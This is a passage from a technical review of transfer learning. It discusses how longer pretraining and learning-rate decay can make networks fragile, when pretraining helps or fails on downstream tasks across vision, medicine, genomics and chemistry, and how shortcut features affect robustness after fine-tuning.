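With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The network learns weak features last, so at some point further pretraining raises the disturbed network's error. The extra pretraining gives the disturbance more features to damage, but it doesn't remove any the network had already learned.

Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a task that needs the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each feature learned in pretraining to its new strength, which adds to the error on the old task. A feature still at exactly zero stays there, like the pair of zero weights above. But in this model, once fine-tuning has converged, having learned more features in pretraining can help the new task and cannot hurt it. The theorem therefore explains the loss of general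 abilities, but not the lower score on instruction following.

The effect also does not always appear. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on those questions kept rising with longer pretraining, while some of its language abilities declined.

### The role of the learning rate

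The saved copies of OLMo-1B came from a single run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the 3-trillion-token copy had also trained at a lower rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay is what makes a network fragile, because it affects sharpness, the curvature S of the loss in its steepest direction. If the loss along that direction is ½Su², a step with learning rate η multiplies u by 1 − ηS, which shrinks u only if S is below 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of very sharp regions, and lowering it lets training enter them. In those regions, the same displacement of the weights along that direction raises the loss more, in proportion to S.

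Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss, to separate the effect of the rate from how well the model learns the new task. Models fine-tuned at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the pretrained model. This seems to happen because the benefit of a step levels off as the step gets larger, while the rotation keeps growing in proportion to step size. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss with less rotation than a few large ones.

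A network may need large training steps, which take it out of the linearized range, to build a missing feature, but these steps also discard existing features. When Rofin and colleagues trained a simplified network with different step sizes, large steps erased many of the pretrained features that the new task did not need, while small steps mostly kept them.

If learning rate decay during pretraining causes the fragility, leaving it out should help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up. Before fine-tuning, these models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower, respectively, than the best models with decay, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The small advantage at 1 billion parameters grew to 0.8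 points when training included another stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Models without decay also ended in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

Learning rate decay probably doesn't fully explain the effect of training length. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, the learning rate fell to zero for every model, and longer training still made models more sensitive. Longer schedules might lead to sharper regions of the loss landscape because they include more steps at low learning rates, but Yano and colleagues mainly compared schedules of equal length, so their results can't show whether this happens.

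### Falling loss and falling accuracy in brain recordings

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) tracks frozen and fine-tuned accuracy in encoders for recordings of electrical brain activity. It covers encoders with 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters, up to 79,910 hours of recordings and 23 downstream tasks. In one encoder with 46 million parameters, the pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between epochs 29 and 49, while average accuracy after full fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another encoder of the same size similarly lost about 2 points, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks. The researchers had picked epoch 29 because its fine-tuned score was high, so the first decline is probably somewhat exaggerated.

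The study did not measure sensitivity to weight changes, so the fine-tuned results could reflect either greater fragility or weaker features. The frozen results are more informative because fragility cannot lower accuracy when the encoder's weights stay fixed during probing. In the smallest encoder trained on the largest collection, the loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949 between epochs 9 and 49, while probe accuracy fell from 52.98% to 51.71%. The features that the tasks needed had therefore become harder for a linear classifier to use.

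Frozen and fine-tuned accuracy also ranked the encoders differently. In 80 of 325 pairs of pretrained encoders, the one that scored higher under a linear probe scored lower after fine-tuning. Larger encoders gained more consistently under fine-tuning than under probing. Pretraining still helped far more than its last epochs hurt. An encoder of the smallest size reached 44.7% when trained from random weights and 52.9% to 55.3% when fine-tuned after full pretraining.

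## Why the benefit of pretraining varies from task to task

BERT, a pretrained text model, improved results on language tasks so much that the field made fine-tuning its default approach, as Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) recall in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. But pretraining on ImageNet makes almost no difference on some medical images, and on one set of genomics tasks, a well-tuned network with no pretraining beat every pretrained model it was compared with.

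Suppressed or missing features could explain part of this unevenness, but so could at least four other things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Ample downstream data | The gain shrinks as labeled examples increase | Vary only the number of labeled examples |
| Mismatched domains | The gain shrinks as the inputs look less like the pretraining data | Vary only the resemblance |
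| Better-scaled weights | Random weights with the pretrained scale give much of the gain | Keep the scale and destroy the features |
| Weak baselines | The gain shrinks when the model trained from scratch gets better tuning | Tune that model properly |
| Suppressed or missing features | The network does worse than one whose pretraining kept the feature, especially when frozen | Vary only what pretraining keeps |

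Several of these explanations can be true of the same task. Most of the well-known comparisons between pretraining and training from scratch did not test the last one.

### How many labels the task has

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared ResNet-50 object detectors that started from ImageNet weights with ones that started from random weights. The detectors, which must draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it, were trained on COCO, a dataset of about 118,000 training photographs. After 180,000 training steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 in average precision and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. Average precision is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed objects and false detections. After 540,000 steps, the detector trained from scratch had caught up, and it had still processed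 fewer images in total than the pretrained one, counting the ImageNet photographs.

They then repeated the comparison with fewer photographs. For these smaller sets, they chose the training settings that suited the pretrained detector and used them for the other detector too.

| COCO training images | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
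| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 images or more, pretraining only saved time. With 1,000, the detector trained from scratch fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one but did much worse on new images, and tuning it separately raised its score only to 5.4. The number of images is a crude measure of how much data a task has. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, the pretrained detector scored 82.7 and the one trained from scratch scored 77.6, even though there were 15,000 training images. Those images contain 2.3 labeled objects on average, compared with about 7 in COCO, and cover 20 categories instead of 80.

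One result fits the idea that pretraining can leave out features a later task needs. When the scoring required a box to match the object closely, training from scratch scored higher than pretraining by 1.0 point with a ResNet-50 and by 0.8 with a deeper network. He and colleagues suggest that pretraining on class labels helps less when a task depends on precise location. A network can learn to classify a dog without encoding exactly where its edges are. But the researchers did not probe the networks for location information, and a difference of one point could have other causes.

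### Photographs that match and labels that don't

Pretraining can add little accuracy when the downstream images resemble the pretraining images but the labels differ in detail. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations, but the gain was tiny on photographs of cars and aircraft. The best network reached 93.3% accuracy on cars with pretraining and 92.7% without. On aircraft, it reached 89.0% with pretraining and 88.8% without.

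ImageNet has 12,455 car photographs, more than the 8,144 in the training set of the cars dataset, so a shortage of car photographs can't be the reason. But ImageNet has only 10 broad classes for cars, such as "sports car", while the cars dataset has 196 classes that specify make, model and year.

We would expect this if ImageNet training does little to make a network preserve the differences between two models of sports car. The later experiments on class separation fit this explanation, since frozen ImageNet features did far worse on cars than fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning evidently built the missing features, or strengthened weak ones, from the same images that a network trained from scratch would use.

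But these features did not cause negative transfer. Kornblith, Shlens and Le found that pretraining helped substantially on every dataset when labels were scarce. On aircraft, training from scratch needed 1,600 images, or 16 per class, to catch up. Fine-tuning also got close to its final accuracy about 17 times faster on average. A cleaner test would be to pretrain two networks on the same car photographs, one with the photographs sorted into 10 classes and the other with 196, and fine-tune both on new photographs. If the finer labels gave a larger gain, neither the amount of data nor the look of the images could explain it.

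### Medical images and the scale of the weights

Medical images differ from ImageNet photographs in both content and labels. An ImageNet photograph usually has one large subject, whereas a doctor may diagnose diabetic eye disease from a few red dots on the retina. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 250,000 retinal photographs and 223,000 chest X-rays. On the retinal photographs, ImageNet pretraining raised the AUROC of a ResNet-50 from 96.4% to 96.7% and did not help most of the smaller networks they designed. The X-ray results were mixed. In the smallest network, pretraining raised the AUROC for edema from 84.9% to 89.8%, but the AUROC for consolidation, another lung condition, fell from 85.3% to 84.3%, a difference within the variation between runs.

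With only 5,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised the ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. A simpler network about a third of its size scored 93.6% from scratch and 93.9% with pretraining. Switching to the smaller network without pretraining would therefore have given more than half of the ResNet's gain.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the remaining gain came from features. They drew new random weights for a ResNet-50, with the same mean and variance in each layer as in the pretrained network. This keeps the scale of the weights but removes the learned features. The table gives the AUROC on retinal photographs in percent.

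| Starting weights | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Random, with the pretrained scale | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Pretrained | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

At 10,000 images, scale alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. Scale also made training much faster. The limited feature reuse seemed to happen mostly in the lowest layers. The researchers got the same effect when they replaced the first layer's pretrained filters with Gabor filters, which are simple striped patterns defined by a formula.

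These findings don't hold for medical images in general. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) repeated the comparison of random weights, pretrained scale and full pretrained weights on five datasets. For ResNet-50 and another convolutional network, the small gains on chest X-rays and tissue slides came largely from scale. A vision transformer gained a lot on the same two datasets, but only with the full pretrained weights. On photographs of skin, the dataset most similar to ImageNet, all the networks benefited from reusing features. The gain therefore depends on the architecture as well as the images, probably because convolutional networks have a built-in preference for local patterns that transformers have to learn.

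### Destroying the features on purpose

X-rays and skin photographs differ in many ways besides their resemblance to ImageNet. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang varied that resemblance more directly in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) by cutting each downstream image into square blocks and shuffling them. Large blocks leave parts of objects intact, while single-pixel blocks preserve only the image's collection of colors. They compared fine-tuning with training from scratch at each block size.

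On photographs and clip art, shuffling the images in smaller blocks reduced the relative advantage of pretraining, as one would expect if the advantage came from reusing visual features. On quick line sketches, the advantage did not decline. Pretrained networks also kept training at a fairly steady speed on shuffled images, while networks trained from scratch slowed down drastically. The pretrained weights therefore also helped in some way other than by providing visual features to reuse.

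Neyshabur and colleagues also looked at which images each network got wrong. The images that only the fine-tuned network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while many of those that only the network trained from scratch got wrong were easy. If pretraining had removed a feature that the task needed and fine-tuning had failed to restore it, one might expect the fine-tuned network to fail on a group of clear images that the other network classified correctly. There was no obvious group like this, which is mild evidence against a serious loss of features on these datasets.

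However, the fine-tuned networks stayed close to their starting weights. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks ended 178 apart in weight space, while two networks trained from scratch ended 822 apart. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned networks gave a network that worked about as well as either, but averaging two networks trained from scratch gave one that worked much worse. The third premise of the 2020 suggestion is more plausible when fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, as it did here.

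### Transfer from tasks with nothing to learn

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, used tasks in which no feature can be useful. They gave the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels, so a network could only memorize them. They measured the epoch at which training accuracy rose fastest and called it t₀.

Pretraining on one set of random labels made it faster to memorize another set for the same photographs. After the first five epochs or so, each additional epoch of pretraining shortened later training by about one epoch. The result was much the same when pretraining used one half of the photographs and the later task used the other. Pretraining on images of pure noise also helped, and for a short period each epoch of it shortened later training by more than one epoch. Assigning new random labels after every epoch removed the benefit, so pretraining helped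 only when the labels stayed fixed.

To find which part of the network held the benefit, the researchers kept the pretrained weights in one part and reset the rest. Keeping either the last layer or the convolutional layers sped up later training. During pretraining, the last layer's weights had grown to almost 24 times their original size, while the convolutional weights had grown by only 14%. Shrinking the last layer's weights back to their original size removed that layer's benefit, but shrinking the convolutional weights made almost no difference.

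The size of the last layer's weights matters because the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is multiplied by them, as in the earlier example of two successive weights. In the convolutional layers, part of the benefit came from the covariance of the weights, which describes the input directions the filters respond to strongly. Yu and Guth could not identify the source of the rest.

Fine-tuning usually discards the old classifier, so the effect of the last layer's size would often disappear, but the convolutional effect would remain. These experiments used one small network and measured only the speed of memorization, so they can't explain better accuracy on new images. They show that a faster start is poor evidence that a downstream task shares features with pretraining.

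### Better baselines in the sciences

Genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting all have large pretrained models, often called foundation models. Many of the papers that introduced these models compared them mainly with one another. Xu and colleagues asked how well a carefully tuned model could do if it were trained only on the target task.

For genomics and satellite images, they started from ordinary convolutional networks. An automatic search chose the width of each layer's filters and the spacing between the inputs to a filter, then tuned the training settings. For time series, they used linear autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Standard automated versions use about five earlier values, and theirs could use up to 512.

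| Domain and measure | Ordinary baseline | Tuned, no pretraining | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks, average score | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks, average score (%) | 73.97 | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| Time series, 28 tasks, error (lower is better) | 0.567 | 0.551 | 0.538 |

Pretraining looks useful in all three domains when compared with an ordinary baseline. With a better-tuned baseline, pretraining fell behind in genomics, its lead in satellite imaging shrank from 4.8 points to less than 1, and its lead in time series shrank by more than half. The tuned baseline for time series forecasting has at most 513 parameters, while the best pretrained model has 5 million.

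A weak baseline thus explains much of the apparent benefit in these fields. The amount of training data also affects the benefit. With only 20% of the training data, two pretrained models beat the tuned network in genomics, and the better of the two had been the weakest of the three tested with all the data.

Yang and colleagues cite the genomics result as evidence that pretrained networks miss features. The evidence is weak because the tuned network also had a different architecture, which the search had fitted to each task. Most of its lead came from tasks that predict histone modifications, chemical changes to the proteins that DNA wraps around. The same architecture might have done even better with pretraining, so isolating the effect of pretraining would require pretraining the tuned network too.

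### Proteins, molecules and clear wins

Pretraining helps more in other scientific fields. It added 8 to 11 points to the 2026 encoders for brain recordings, with the same architecture, and up to 6.7 points in Zhao and colleagues' comparison on molecular properties. Neither comparison included a search for the best supervised model, so the lesson from genomics applies to both, but differences this large would be hard to remove by tuning alone.

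Pretraining can help a protein model on a task even when more pretraining brings no further improvement. These models learn by filling in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) ran 370 experiments with frozen models of about 38 to 650 million parameters. They trained linear models on the frozen models' representations to predict properties such as melting temperature, location in the cell and how strongly a protein binds to an antibody.

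Their controls test several of the rival explanations. Comparison with a plain list of the amino acids shows whether the pretrained representation helps at all. An untrained network tests whether the architecture alone is enough, and a network with randomly rearranged pretrained weights tests the effect of weight scale. Earlier layers, smaller models and copies saved earlier in training show whether the task needs anything that pretraining learns late.

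Pretrained models beat the plain list on almost all tasks. On most tasks, though, results did not keep improving with larger models, deeper layers or longer pretraining, and they depended on low-level features that the models had learned early. Li and colleagues conclude that filling in amino acids is a poor match for many of the things biologists want to predict. The plateau in results suggests missing features more than suppressed ones, because suppression should make results decline as pretraining continues.

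That kind of decline appears in models of small molecules. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained transformers to fill in hidden symbols in text descriptions of molecules, then tested them on 36 tasks. They followed one model with 4.87 million parameters through four passes over 42.4 billion tokens. Its pretraining loss fell throughout, but on 26 of the 36 tasks, linear probe results tended to be worse when the loss was lower. Fine-tuned results leveled off early, and average performance peaked before the end of the first pass.

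The loss also kept falling on the molecules in the downstream tasks, so unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain the decline. The amount of labeled data and the baseline were the same for all the saved copies. The remaining explanation is that the representation itself changed, making the needed properties harder to extract with a linear classifier. Larger models usually did better under both probing and fine-tuning, so the decline may be partly due to the limited capacity of small models. The experiment compares shorter with longer pretraining, and doesn't show that either is worse than none.

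### Overlap between learned features and the target

A common piece of advice is to pretrain on data that resemble the downstream data, and researchers have proposed many ways to measure the distance between datasets. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, prove that such distances can be misleading. Suppose two tasks have the same inputs, with correct answers f_s(x) and f_t(x) plus noise of variance σ². The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is then

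D = E[(f_s(x) − f_t(x))²] / (2σ²).

If f_t is ten times f_s, the squared difference is 81 times the average square of f_s. But the tasks need the same feature, and a probe only has to multiply it by ten. If f_t is instead the same size as f_s but uncorrelated with it, the squared difference is only 2 times the average square of f_s, yet the pretrained feature is useless. By this measure, the task that transfers perfectly is about 40 times as far away as the one that does not transfer.

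In their theory, the benefit of pretraining depends on how much of the target function the pretrained features can express. They work this out for a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions. The correct output is β_sᵀx for the source task and β_tᵀx for the target task, where β_s and β_t are unit vectors at an angle θ. The input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. If pretraining starts from very small weights and has unlimited data, every hidden unit ends up computing a multiple of β_sᵀx. This is an extreme form of suppression, since the network keeps only that feature.

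With n noise-free downstream examples, where n is less than d, the expected squared errors are

- from scratch: 1 − n/d,
- frozen features: sin²θ + sin²θ/(n − 2),
- fine-tuned: (1 − n/d)(2 − 2cos θ).

The examples determine the weights along only n of the d directions. In the remaining directions, a network trained from scratch leaves the weights near zero, so its error there scales with the squared length of β_t, which is 1. A fine-tuned network leaves them at their pretrained values, so its error there scales with the squared distance between β_t and β_s, which is 2 − 2cos θ. Fine-tuning therefore helps if θ is below 60° and hurts if it is above. The table gives the errors for d = 500, where a network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.

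| Angle θ | Examples | From scratch | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 100 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 30° | 400 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 100 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 45° | 400 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 75° | 100 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 75° | 400 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

At 45° with 400 examples, the same pretrained network causes negative transfer when frozen and helps when fine-tuned. Pretraining can therefore still help after the network has lost every feature but one. Once there are more examples than input dimensions, fine-tuning and training from scratch give the same result, much as they did for the detectors trained on the full COCO dataset. With frozen features, the error never falls below sin²θ.

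The theory also implies that when fine-tuning causes negative transfer, the harm is greatest with the fewest labels. In the experiments on detectors and retinal photographs, pretraining instead helped most where labels were scarcest. In the theory's terms, ImageNet features overlap well with those tasks, which counts against severe suppression there. However, a real network keeps many features and can't be described by a single angle.

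With label noise, the error of a network trained from scratch is σ²/(n/d − 1) just above n = d, which becomes very large as n approaches d. Near that point, even pretraining on an unrelated function appears to help, because the baseline is so bad. A suitable penalty on large weights would prevent the large error, so the apparent benefit is a mathematical version of the weak-baseline problem.

Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern for frozen features in networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They built a target function from 100 units and created the source function by deleting some of them, so they knew which features pretraining would miss. The more units they deleted, the fewer downstream examples it took for training from scratch to outperform the pretrained features.

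For real networks, nobody knows the overlap in advance. If researchers infer it from how well transfer worked, they can't then use it to explain the transfer. Sagawa and Kojima tried two substitutes for it on their chemical models, the curvature of the pretraining loss and a distance based on the gradients of the two tasks, but neither reliably predicted downstream results. The theorem about distances covers only tasks with the same inputs and different labels, whereas moving from photographs to X-rays changes both.

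### When it helps to keep fewer features

A representation can be better for keeping fewer features. The frozen network in this theory has one weight to learn instead of 500, so noise in the labels harms it much less. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) works out how many directions a pretrained representation should keep.

In their model, pretraining is principal component analysis of unlabeled data, which finds the directions in which the inputs vary most. The inputs have p dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where it is λ. A linear model then learns the downstream task from labeled examples, using only the top m components. How well pretraining finds the special direction depends on the number of unlabeled examples, n_u. With γ = p/n_u, the squared cosine between the true direction and the top component approaches

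c = (1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)),

or zero if γ is at least (λ − 1)². Take λ = 3. With a quarter as many unlabeled examples as dimensions, c is 0 and the top component is worthless. With equal numbers it is 0.5, and with ten times as many examples as dimensions it is 0.93.

Keeping only the top component is therefore a bad idea when pretraining data are scarce, because the component may point the wrong way. When pretraining data are plentiful and labels are few, keeping a few components works best if the task depends on the highest-variance directions. When labels are plentiful too, they are enough to estimate all the linear model's weights well, so dropping components mostly loses information. If the task depends mainly on low-variance directions, keeping only a few components is less often worthwhile.

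Njaradi and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from throughout pretraining. They trained linear probes to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative and varied how many principal components each probe could use. With 2,000 labeled examples, probes on copies from later in pretraining benefited from using fewer components. With larger labeled sets, keeping nearly all the components worked best. With only about 100 examples, the best number of components was again large, which the researchers attribute to a weak match between the task and the directions with the most variance.

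The same narrow representation can therefore help a task with 2,000 labels and hurt one with many more, even if both need the same features. Choosing the number of components after pretraining is safer than suppressing some during pretraining, because the full representation remains available for a task that needs it.

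## Shortcuts and robustness after transfer

Most of the accuracies so far were measured on test data that resemble the downstream training data, which can hide a network's reliance on a shortcut. When the shortcut fails, the remedy depends on whether the network has lost the core feature or still has it but doesn't use it. If the feature is still there, changing the final classifier should fix much of the problem.

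A standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is a shortcut because it matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The other 240 of the 4,795 training images fall into two mismatched groups of 184 and 56. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst.

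Kirichenko and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of this dataset. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain gray background. The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Training images | Tested on ordinary backgrounds | Tested on gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
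| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Gray backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The bias in the training data hardly affected accuracy on gray backgrounds, so even the network that had never seen a mismatch could recognize the birds. The network in the last row was trained only on gray backgrounds and can't have learned the background shortcut, yet it did about as badly on ordinary images as the network trained with a 95% match. Low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network relies on a shortcut, because unfamiliar backgrounds can also lower it.

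### Retraining the last layer

The method that Kirichenko and colleagues use to replace the classifier, called deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out images and balance the groups, keeping all of the smallest group and an equally large random subset of each of the others.
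4. Compute the frozen representation of each of these images, rescale every unit to the same variance, and train a new linear classifier on the result.

In the balanced set, water appears behind landbirds as often as behind waterbirds, so relying on the background no longer helps the new classifier predict the label. For Waterbirds, this set has only about 500 images, while the representation has 2,048 units. The researchers therefore add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and average ten classifiers trained on different random subsets. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%.

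The next table compares this method with ordinary training and with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the worst group and requires a group label for every training example. The network was BERT for the two text datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
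| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Whether two sentences agree | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Retraining one layer recovered about as much worst-group accuracy as retraining the whole network with group labels. But on Waterbirds, it lowered average accuracy on data with the original bias from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps predict the label in that data.

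Training more of the network on the balanced images did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced Waterbirds images alone and reached 89.3% accuracy. When they retrained all the layers from scratch on those images, accuracy was only 35.6%, because a few hundred photographs are far too few for a network to learn what a bird looks like.

Researchers later found that retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out data seem as biased as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that neural collapse explained this. If the representations of all training images in a class converge to one point, the majority group determines where that point lies. Held-out images would not have collapsed this way, so retraining on them might give a fairer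 classifier. But on the same four datasets, collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs. Retraining helped when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, but not when its groups had the same proportions.

Some methods, such as automatic feature reweighting, achieve this balance without group labels. This method weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the right answer. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. Examples on which the shortcut fails tend to have a low p, so the weighting roughly balances the groups. Retraining thus seems to help because the balanced data gives better evidence about which features to trust, while the representation does not change.

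### The gap that remains

Yang and colleagues argue that the recovery is incomplete. They use the two-part images described earlier, which have an easy digit on top and a harder picture below, with the digit matching the label 99% of the time. For pictures of clothing, they report 97% accuracy with direct training and 94% after last-layer retraining; for cars and trucks, the figures are 90% and 81%. They conclude that the biased networks lack features that direct training would have built.

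The figures appear to come from a chart by Kirichenko and colleagues. Yang and colleagues describe the higher figures as the result of direct training on balanced data, but Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested those reference networks on images with the top half blacked out, so the networks never had to ignore a misleading digit. On Waterbirds, a network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 2.8 points lower on ordinary images than on gray ones, and a similar effect could account for the whole 3-point gap on clothing.

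Two smaller differences could also lower the retrained layer's score relative to the reference score. The layer was retrained on a balanced part of the held-out fifth of the data, which is a small sample for fitting a classifier. Its score is for the worst of four groups, whereas the paper describes the reference score only as accuracy. If that is an average over all images, it would tend to be higher even for an equally good network.

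A control experiment in the same paper better shows what the biased networks learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digits alone, then retrained the last layer on balanced two-part images. Accuracy was 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Telling a coat from a dress evidently takes little more than the edge and outline detectors that digits require, so the biased network's 94% is weak evidence that it learned anything about clothing. For vehicles, the biased network's 81% is about 20 points above the control, so it learned a good deal about cars and trucks despite the digit shortcut. The remaining 9 points are the more plausible case of a missing or weak feature.

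When the digit always matched the label, retraining gave about the same accuracy as the control for both clothing and vehicles. In this extreme case, training on the two-part images showed no sign of building the harder feature, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' conclusion that an easy feature can keep a model from learning a harder one.

In the paper's third experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to sort colored digits into five classes, with one color associated with each class. The baseline, which is fairer than those in the first two experiments, was the same network trained on digits with random colors. It had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

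| Training images where the color matches the class | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

The gap to the reference is 3 points with 5% exceptions and 17 points with none. Both sides in the dispute are therefore partly right, because a network that fails completely on the exceptions can still represent most of the core feature, but the shortcut leaves that feature less usable as exceptions become rare. The experiment does not distinguish a missing feature from a weak or nonlinear one. The networks also trained for only five epochs, so longer training might have changed the gap.

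Retraining only the last layer is less effective against texture bias in ImageNet networks. On images where shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same pictures raised it to 81.4%. Much of the bias must therefore lie in earlier layers, which either represent shape weakly or don't compute some aspects of it at all.

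### Where the core features come from

The networks in most of these benchmarks were pretrained on ImageNet, so their core features may have come from that pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by removing either the pretraining or the training on the biased data. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer.

| Training before the last layer is refitted | Waterbirds | CelebA |
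|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased data | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Biased data only | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, pretraining supplied most of what the classifier needed, which is the opposite of what the 2020 suggestion implies. A few thousand pictures are not enough to learn bird features from scratch. On CelebA, a much larger dataset, training on the biased data alone was nearly enough. These results weaken Waterbirds as evidence that networks learn core features despite a shortcut, because the network there mostly had to keep features it already had.

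Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, made the comparison across many more networks, including 78 each on Waterbirds and CelebA. They retrained the last layer of every network on balanced data to measure how well the network represented the core feature. One network, a ConvNeXt pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, scored 94.0% on Waterbirds without training on the biased images and 94.3% with it. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in that version of ImageNet.

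On satellite images and chest X-rays, which look unlike ImageNet photographs, every network improved after training on the target data. Pretraining still mattered for the satellite images, where a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive. Supervised pretraining gave the best core features overall, and contrastive methods were nearly as good.

The choice of robust training method mattered much less. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, and ordinary training had 68.8%. After Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of both models, the scores were 90.0% and 91.1%. After this step, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points on any of the six datasets. These methods seem to work mainly by changing how much weight the classifier gives each feature.

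On every dataset but the X-rays, networks with higher accuracy on the biased data also did better after retraining. This is compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that losses with better ImageNet accuracy gave worse features for other tasks, because here the label stays the same and only the groups change. A network can discard differences between two species of gull without becoming worse at recognizing waterbirds.

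In many of the CelebA networks, training on the biased data made the shortcut feature, gender, harder to predict from the representation, even though gender correlated with the label. Fine-tuning can therefore suppress a feature that becomes harmful under later conditions, and this suppression improves robustness.

### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

A model can also learn a shortcut in pretraining and keep it after fine-tuning, even when the downstream data do not contain it. This happens for the same reason as in Tahir and colleagues' linear networks, where fine-tuning left the pretrained weights unchanged in directions that the downstream examples did not cover.

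Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove this for a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss. Suppose all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W, the loss has a minimum, and gradient descent starts from the pretrained weights w₀. With a suitable learning rate, the weights converge to

w = w* + P w₀,

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data and P projects onto the directions perpendicular to W.

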